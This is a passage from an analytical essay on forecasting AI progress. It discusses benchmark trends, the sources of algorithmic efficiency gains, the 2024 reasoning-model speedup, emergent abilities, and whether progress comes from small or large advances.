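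AI falls even further short on freelance work, but it is improving rapidly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best AI passed on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, or about 38 projects. The interval was eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so the pass rate doubled about every three months, though part of the increase came from better software around the models.

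Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, gives an example of the remaining failures in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He asked the model to rebuild a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thinks the work Fable produced would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. The first version was joyless, though, and the next was childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of its being pointed out, but never noticed any of them itself.

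A forecaster can move the date back if judgment is improving more slowly than coding but just as steadily, but extending the coding trend won't give a date if models need a new way to learn judgment. The improvements at METR, at Epoch and in freelance work favor a delay, though each comparison covers a year or less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the speedup since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. The podcaster Rob Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

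### Would more scale or better engineering be enough?

People who expect the trend to continue can point to abilities that AI gained this way after critics predicted it would not. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. A panelist had also told Yudkowsky that AI could not soon do a certain kind of pronoun test, and language models passed 90% on that kind of test in 2019.

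This record is a good reason to distrust any argument that a model can never learn something because no text spells it out, but it is weaker evidence on whether scale alone is enough. Four years of larger models raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 by only five percentage points, and most of the remaining gain came after OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Developers may be able to scale that method too, but Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain as large as one generation of GPT would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. A list of failed predictions also leaves out those that have held up so far, such as Patel's complaint about continual learning.

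Another reply is that engineers can work around a gap without closing it. A model with frozen weights can write notes about what it has learned and read them before its next task. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, newer models are getting better at this, and the method should become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. In the essay's example of what can go wrong, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignores it. Developers could also train models to write better notes by rewarding them for doing well on later tasks that depend on the notes.

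Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing what is in a model's context. This probably works well for facts, such as a client's preferences or the reason for an old decision. It is less clear that it works for skills, since a saxophone student with excellent notes still has to practice, or for the kind of knowledge Byrnes's argument is about, which builds on itself for months.

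Engineers could also update the weights after release, perhaps by retraining a model from time to time on its own work. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggests the obstacle is mainly economic, because each company would need its own copy of the model, and that copy would have to start learning again whenever the developer released a better one. Another reader doubts that a slow-learning model would be useful. If it needed a hundred times as many examples as a person, someone would have to correct it hundreds of times before it changed its behavior. On that view, continual learning is of little use until models can also learn from few examples, which is the problem Sutskever raises.

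### What if scaling stalled?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI. He asks how long the missing discovery would take and answers with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted A years will probably last about A more. The chance that the wait ends within the next t years is then

t / (A + t)

This formula has the same form as Laplace's rule for an event that has not happened yet. The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an even chance of an advance of that size within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He points out that many people expect AGI to take about three to five years without any new paradigm.

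The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as important as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as important as deep learning. Alexander's list of discoveries includes one such wait, the 43 years between multilayer neural networks in 1967 and modern deep learning. He thinks the rule is too pessimistic today because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them. But the rule may also be too optimistic, because the next major advance may not be the one AGI requires.

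A new method might need less time to mature than the transformer did. Alexander attributes the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT mostly to scaling up, and companies already have the hardware. Experiments are also becoming cheaper. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation in a human lifetime, costs about $200,000 today and will cost about $30,000 in five years. The commenter thought cheap computation and extra research alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, but that the success of language models strengthened the case.

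Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the many proposals they already have, and then progress would resume at the old rate. He concludes that extrapolating from language models may give the right date for AGI even if those models never become AGI themselves.

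A determined search would shorten the wait for a new method, but that alone wouldn't keep progress on the old trend. A median wait of four months means an 88% chance of success within a year, which is plausible only if somebody already has the right idea and has made it work on a small scale. The new method would also have to start at the level language models had reached. Reasoning models are an encouraging precedent because they built on existing language models and were followed by faster progress. LeCun's approach might first have to catch up with language models.

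Sutskever and LeCun have founded companies to look for new methods, and many other researchers are working on continual learning. A stall would bring more people and computing power to a search that is already under way.

Progress might not even stall clearly. If continual learning is what's missing, models could keep improving on benchmarks and bringing in more revenue for years while still being unable to get better at a job through experience, as a person does. By Alexander's reasoning, companies would then have little incentive to switch.

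His argument therefore supports expecting a fairly short wait, with a substantial chance of a long one. Lifland and colleagues' trend line reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If building one also requires a discovery as important as the transformer, Lindy's law gives only about a 10% chance that somebody makes that discovery by then. The chance would be higher if Alexander is right that research has sped up, but the discovery would have to be nearly certain to arrive on time to keep AI on the trend line.

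## Has AI progress come from many small advances or a few large ones?

Estimating the wait for another discovery as important as the transformer is only useful if discoveries of that size drive progress. If progress comes mostly from hundreds of small improvements, forecasters can extrapolate their combined effect, but if it comes mostly from a few large ideas, the trend could change whenever one arrives or fails to arrive. The rise in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and the speedup around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024 both provide evidence about which is true.

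### The 22,000-fold gain

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied hundreds of language models and estimated that better training methods had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. That is a halving every eight months, or a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations had produced this gain. They built a small modern transformer and replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time. The parts they replaced included the way the network represents word order, the method that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range, and the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text as well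 as before. Most of the modern parts individually saved less than half the compute, and newer schedules for adjusting the speed of learning made almost no difference.

Multiplying all the separate gains, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, efficiency improved only 7.9-fold. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying published gains will overestimate the total. They then multiplied the 7.9 by other people's estimates for three things they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x). The result is about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

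### Gains that grow with compute

The shortfall may be due to the models' small size, since some ideas help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly.

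The exponent b, which sets how quickly error falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. This small difference has a large effect because halving the removable error takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, or about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a transformer.

The transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the older method grows with the compute used. That advantage was about eightfold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and the researchers estimated it at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. According to their fitted curves, it slightly more than doubles each time compute grows tenfold.

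A correction to how developers split extra compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on size, so that a tenfold increase in compute would mean a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that size and data should grow at the same rate, so that the same increase would make each about 3.2 times as large. This approach is called "Chinchilla" scaling, after the model the team trained. Its advantage is only about 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but about sevenfold at 10²³ FLOP, the scale of GPT-3, according to a formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix.

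The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. Because the individual gains multiply, each one's share of the total is calculated from its logarithm.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
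| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6x | 12% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88% of the reconstructed efficiency gain. Genewein and colleagues credit the past decade's efficiency gains mostly to many small changes, but this reconstruction suggests nearly the opposite.

The reconstruction is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap. The original estimate may also be too high. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the largest models also tend to be built with the best methods, and that correcting for this might cut the estimate about tenfold, which would more than close the gap.

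### Why the curve looked smooth

Two large ideas can look like a steady stream of improvements because the compute of notable models grew steadily, by about 4.1-fold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world where researchers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then discover nothing else. If the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, anyone who measures efficiency against LSTMs will find a further tenfold gain after 2018, or nearly 40% a year, even though nobody has improved the algorithm.

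Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that grow larger each year but otherwise stay the same. The series' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend may therefore be assuming a continuing supply of new discoveries, even though only the size of the models is changing.

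The gain would also have been far smaller without larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from an AI research group, uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. If developers had trained nothing larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same innovations would have given only a 155-fold gain. The essay also suggests that some of the 12% from other innovations may depend on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

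If algorithmic efficiency rises partly because compute does, the two factors that make up effective compute are not independent. A shortage of chips or money would then slow both and push the forecast date back by more than the usual calculation suggests.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 of GPT-3's 175 billion. The conclusion about 2023 therefore requires extending the curves across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. If the true difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively, but the transformer and Chinchilla would still account for most of it. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and never made the same effort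 for LSTMs.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the result and finds scale dependence plausible. He doubts that it explains everything, because models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains that improvement more easily. Millidge (2025) goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributing most algorithmic progress to better data. Companies now filter their training text heavily and use strong models to write new examples. They spend billions of dollars a year on data, which suggests that it is valuable to them.

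An experiment from September 2026 supports this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest dataset made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training roughly 15 times as efficient over the six years, or about 1.57 times per year. This is much less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

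Better datasets came from a long series of modest improvements in collecting and filtering text, so this result supports the view that progress has come from many small advances. But it may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its trainers must choose its data carefully, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that compute savings understate the value of the newer recipes, because much of the work on them went into keeping large training runs from breaking down.

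Byrnes found a similar pattern in the falling cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the model in 2019, and a hobbyist-scale program called nanochat now matches it for $73. In his guess at the sources of this 600-fold saving, no single factor dominates: hardware accounts for a factor of six, learning algorithms for five, engineering for 2.5 and data for eight.

These findings conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' less than they seem to. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so a comparison that starts with it in 2019 leaves out the largest discovery. The transformer accounts for most of the measured gain since 2012, but the gains in training efficiency since 2019 have come from many sources.

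### Could anyone have foreseen the transformer?

Gundlach and colleagues think scale-dependent innovations are hard to recognize early because they can look modest in small experiments, and some might make small models worse. Finding out how a new design will perform at 10²² FLOP takes a lot of compute, and nobody could have plotted how the transformer's performance scales before it was introduced in 2017.

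But such innovations also become harder to miss as compute grows, because their advantage over older methods grows too. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A well-built transformer would now be perhaps 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one would be perhaps 100 times as efficient, so whoever tried it would notice. This suggests a specific mechanism for Carl Shulman's claim that new methods follow new hardware. More compute allows more experiments and makes each one more likely to reveal a good idea.

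The Chinchilla correction fits this account well. Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion partly because they experimented on small models. Their mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and Byrnes points out that researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it earlier would have required many expensive runs for little benefit. So although nobody could say in 2019 what the correction would be, its timing was tied to the growth of compute.

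A forecaster who assumed that developers would keep scaling up LSTMs would have missed the 352-fold gain from the transformer and the 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla, which together make a gain of about 1,300-fold. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, making up that difference takes about five years, so this forecaster would have expected the performance of 2023 to arrive around 2028.

Someone who expected methods to keep improving at their past rate, without knowing how, would have forecast much better than someone who extended the curve of a single method, even though most of the improvement came from one discovery. Hernandez and Brown measured 1.7-fold progress a year in image recognition, or about 340-fold over eleven years. That is a tenth of the gain Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, and would have made the forecast one or two years late.

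### The speedup of 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. To see whether they changed the pace of progress, researchers need a measure that works for models from before and after that date. Few benchmarks work for both, because most soon become too easy for the newest models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

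score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best fit all 1,324 scores from 179 models.

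Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single number can't describe everything a model does. For example, Anthropic's models scored higher on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted and lower on one that uses images. Still, index scores explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so the index isn't just an artifact of how Epoch chose its tests.

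In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of progress: this index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch tested how well each curve predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked it against the following six months, then added another AI model and repeated the test.

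On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning line started higher, indicating a one-off jump, and rose two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The data show that progress sped up, but the speedup may have been gradual, with no single break.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so developers may not have trained for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes any change hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so they may overstate the speedup in work that is harder to check.

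### Did reasoning models cause it?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to before the release of the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch fitted two connected lines to the best scores on the index from late 2021 to the end of 2025. The lines fit best when they met at April 8, 2024, with the rate rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons puts the bend in October 2024, with growth speeding up by only 40%.

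The April date is weaker evidence than it looks, because this method forces the two lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in September 2024 and faster growth afterwards, connected lines could not show the jump, so the best fit would start the steeper line earlier to make up the height. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and other models, if extended backwards, cross in about February 2024. The method could therefore place the bend in the spring even if nothing changed until the fall.

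The evidence is better for an earlier change in the scores of non-reasoning models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score among these models rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the next year, ending with GPT-4.5. The 2023 scores are uncertain by several points, and GPT-4.5 was unusually large, but something other than long reasoning was probably helping too. Epoch notes that AI companies were turning toward reinforcement learning around this time.

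Even the advance that came with reasoning models combined several changes made within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computation on each question, and had them write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the first of these models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute, though they cost more to run.

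Most of the later progress came from developing the method further. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. On Epoch's index, GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI gained 21 points in 15 months without a new base model.

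### What someone extending the old line would have missed

Epoch's trend line for the older kind of model rises by about 6.4 points a year. In December 2024 the line was at about 134.3, with a 90% range up to 139.2. o1's score of 142.7 was above that range, about 1.3 years ahead of the trend.

The gap then widened because the new line was steeper. By June 2026 the old line would have reached about 144, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The old line would not have reached that score until around May 2029, nearly three years later.

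Someone forecasting before o1-preview would probably have done even worse, because Epoch fitted the old line to models released up to February 2025, months after the first reasoning models. Only five record-setting models on Epoch's list came out before o1-preview, and a line through those five rises by just 2.3 points a year.

The old trend did better at predicting METR's time horizons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 19 minutes in June 2024. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the longest would have been about 5.5 hours in November 2026. METR reported 27 hours, though on different tasks, and the old trend would have taken another 16 months to reach that. An error of one to three years is small if transformative AI is forecast for the 2050s, but some forecasters now expect it in only one to three years.

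The speedup relied on reinforcement learning, an old technique, and did not require a new kind of network. But training on successful attempts works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves one problem in a million will almost certainly learn nothing from a thousand tries, while one that solves one in ten will have about a hundred successes to learn from. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because ordinary training had made models good enough to succeed sometimes. Epoch AI likewise thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

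So the trend in compute and data helped make the discovery possible. A forecaster in 2022 might have reasoned that reinforcement learning would work once models solved enough problems by themselves, and watched for that point. This would have helped predict when it would work, but not how much faster progress would then become. Forethought says there is still no formula for how the benefit of this kind of training changes with scale.

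### Hanson's case for small advances

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people exaggerate the importance of large discoveries. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements, and that AI has been no exception. Part of his evidence is that if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same distribution in most fields. He would expect a field with unusually large breakthroughs to have unusually concentrated citations. But he acknowledges that citations might reflect only how a paper ranks within its field, in which case every field would look alike however large its best discoveries were.

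Yudkowsky was impressed by AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that discarded human knowledge of Go and became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how large earthquakes usually are. He said two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

A reader objected with the example of the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements went into it, none of which produced a nuclear explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Small advances can therefore add up to a sudden result if a technology works only when all of them are in place.

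In the 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, published by AI Impacts, Hanson explains why the size of advances matters for forecasting. His example assumes that the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is 0.5%. If it depends on a great many small steps, it will take about 200 years, give or take perhaps 10%, and is very unlikely to arrive much sooner.

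In a simple model, the work consists of k equally difficult steps, done one after another, and each step has a constant chance of being finished per unit of time. The chance of a surprisingly early finish, in half the average time or less, falls from 39% with one step to 3% with ten and practically zero with a hundred. The standard deviation of the finishing time, as a share of the average, is 1/√k, which gives Hanson's 10% when k is 100.

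In 2019, Hanson forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks far too late, but the forecast depended mainly on his view of how much work remained, so his claim about the sizes of advances could still be right.

The evidence on training efficiency supports Hanson's claim about how many advances are small, but not his claim about how much the small ones contribute. Dario Amodei says the improvements AI companies find are often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and only occasionally tenfold, which fits Hanson's pattern of many small advances and a few large ones. But it would take about 32 gains of 1.2-fold to equal the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer, and more if the small gains overlap. Hanson also argues that a large idea needs many small ones to make it work, which smooths out progress. For example, developers rely on many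 engineering improvements to train huge transformers without the runs breaking down.

By his own test, the transformer and the training of reasoning models are two large advances within about seven years, so they should make him somewhat more inclined to expect others. But two are too few to estimate the rate reliably. If large advances arrive at random, two in the twelve years from 2012 to 2024 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with average rates from one every 50 years to one every 20 months.

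## Can smooth progress bring a sudden arrival, or a breakthrough a slow one?

Large advances are hard to count from the shape of a curve. A curve can jump without a discovery when a known method that improves steadily suddenly begins to succeed at something. Many separate sudden events, including discoveries, can also add up to a smooth curve.

### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^100. That is 0.003% at 90% reliability per step, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%. Tests of single steps would show a gain of nine percentage points and then less than one, while tests of whole tasks would show a useless system becoming fairly good and then dependable.

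The number of steps that the AI can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles H. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks can show progress flattening out while the length of task that AI can complete still grows exponentially. The formula is a simplification, since the same paper finds that models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

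The change is quick but not instantaneous. If H doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons recently have, the chance of completing a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% in about 16 months. Under METR's own formula, with β at 0.86, the same rise takes about 27 months. Anyone who regularly measured success rates would have a year or more of warning.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

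Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

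A problem that seems to need a breakthrough may only need more scale. For example, a test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the design was at fault and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

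*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. The paper found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a five-digit answer entirely right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time.

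Schaeffer and his coauthors found that the arithmetic of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they counted wrong answers but asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also produced an apparently sudden ability in image networks, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a strict enough score.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six of the tests, they found that as models grew, they gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But the researchers could not tell from this at what size accuracy would start to rise. For someone who needs a correct sum, a steady fall in the number of wrong digits is useful only for predicting when the sums will be right.

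Later work partly supported both sides. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's error in predicting text falls below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even when scoring gives partial credit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. That share depends partly on how researchers run the tests, though. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from the research so far that well-chosen scores remove only some of the irregularity.

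*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits neither side's original position. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random starting points. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that had mostly learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful copies grew gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they could see a sudden jump in ability even though the chance of success had risen gradually.

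The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so the scoring had not created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful copies first appeared, but most copies did not succeed until the models were larger. The team found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture that included MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others never did, while a model three times as large learned the format every time.

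These experiments used small models, because nobody can afford to train a leading model 200 times. If large models behave the same way, the chance that a training run picks up a skill rises with compute, much like a hazard rate. Luck would then determine which model has the skill first, even though the trend determines the odds.

A sudden gain in ability can also follow gradual changes inside the model. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built up useful internal features while their scores stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Researchers who can recognize such features might be able to anticipate a gain before test scores improve.

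### The last bottleneck

Smooth progress can also have a sudden effect when AI takes over a job piece by piece. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job then goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year, the job takes five years to become twice as fast and nine years to become ten times as fast. In the tenth year people no longer limit the speed at all.

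By this formula, automating 99% of a job makes it 100 times as fast if the remaining 1% takes only 1% of the time, but it often takes more. A car that drives itself 99% of the time but may need help at any moment still needs a driver for the whole trip. A taxi company would therefore save almost nothing on drivers' wages until the last 1% was solved, when it could save nearly all of them.

The remaining part may also be the slowest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the argument that AI may speed up drug discovery without curing diseases much sooner, because clinical trials take years. If discovery took four years and trials took six, instant discovery would cut the total from ten years to six, and further improvements in discovery would save no more time. A later advance that shortened the trials would then appear to do far more,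 although it would depend on the earlier one.

A final bottleneck might be overcome through larger models or a new idea. For example, continual learning could be the last thing that keeps companies from replacing their engineers. Company accounts would show much the same jump whether developers solved it by scaling up present methods or by inventing a new one.

Across the whole economy, the jumps may partly average out. Companies can reorganize work so that one person handles the difficult 1% of many jobs. Different occupations would also lose their last bottlenecks at different times, so total output might rise smoothly even if every occupation changed abruptly.

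### How sudden events make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that something similar happens inside language models. They wanted to explain how a model's average error can fall so smoothly with size while particular abilities appear abruptly. They assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call "quanta", and that a model either has a given skill or doesn't. Models learn the most useful skills first. The frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law, so the k-th most common skill comes up with a probability proportional to

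1 / k^(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors whenever it needs one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the skills it lacks gives an avoidable error proportional to

1 / n^α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size. The error then falls as a power of size, as in the scaling laws that researchers measure. The model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills, and most are so rare, that the separate steps blend into a smooth curve.

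Michaud and colleagues tested this reasoning on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits, out of 100 binary digits, was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 630 times as frequent as the hundredth most common. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, at roughly a particular network size or amount of data, and learned the common ones first. The average error over all the subtasks still followed a smooth power law.

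The evidence from real language is more mixed. Michaud's team compared seven models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. On some words the error dropped all at once at a certain size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This may be because several skills help to predict one word, which would be consistent with the theory, or because learning is gradual. The team said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn comes in separate pieces. They also suspected that some of the sharp drops were noise, and suggested training several copies of each model to check. Zhao and colleagues later did this with small models. Their results fell into two groups, which suggests that at least some skills are all-or-nothing.

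The theory has had partial success since then. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts fairly accurately how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it for developers who are running out of new text.

If the theory is right, a forecaster can predict the average error of the next model without knowing which skills it will learn. To predict whether it will learn a particular skill, Michaud and his coauthors suggest estimating how often that skill would help predict the training text. In their theory, a skill that comes up a tenth as often takes ten times as much text to learn.

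Suppose AI needs one more skill to do a scientist's job. If that skill is rare in the training data, a model will learn it once it passes a certain size. If the skill never helps predict the data, no model will learn it, whatever its size, and developers will need a different way to train. The smooth curve of average error would look the same in either case.

### The choice of vertical axis

Whether a curve has a jump also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On a linear axis, that step is larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

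*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI is right for judging the size of an advance. Such a measure would need each unit to represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree does on a thermometer. Epoch AI's capabilities index rises in a fairly straight line while METR's time horizons grow exponentially, but Lewis considers these essentially the same trend plotted on different axes. Each additional 6% on METR's tasks roughly doubles a model's horizon. He suspects that the growth is exponential partly because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them.

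In another example, the automation formula implies that AI is doing half of software engineers' work if it doubles their speed, and 95% if it makes them 20 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's uplift forecast, the automated share would go from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% at five-month intervals. The same forecast would show accelerating growth on a chart of speed but slowing growth on a chart of the share automated.

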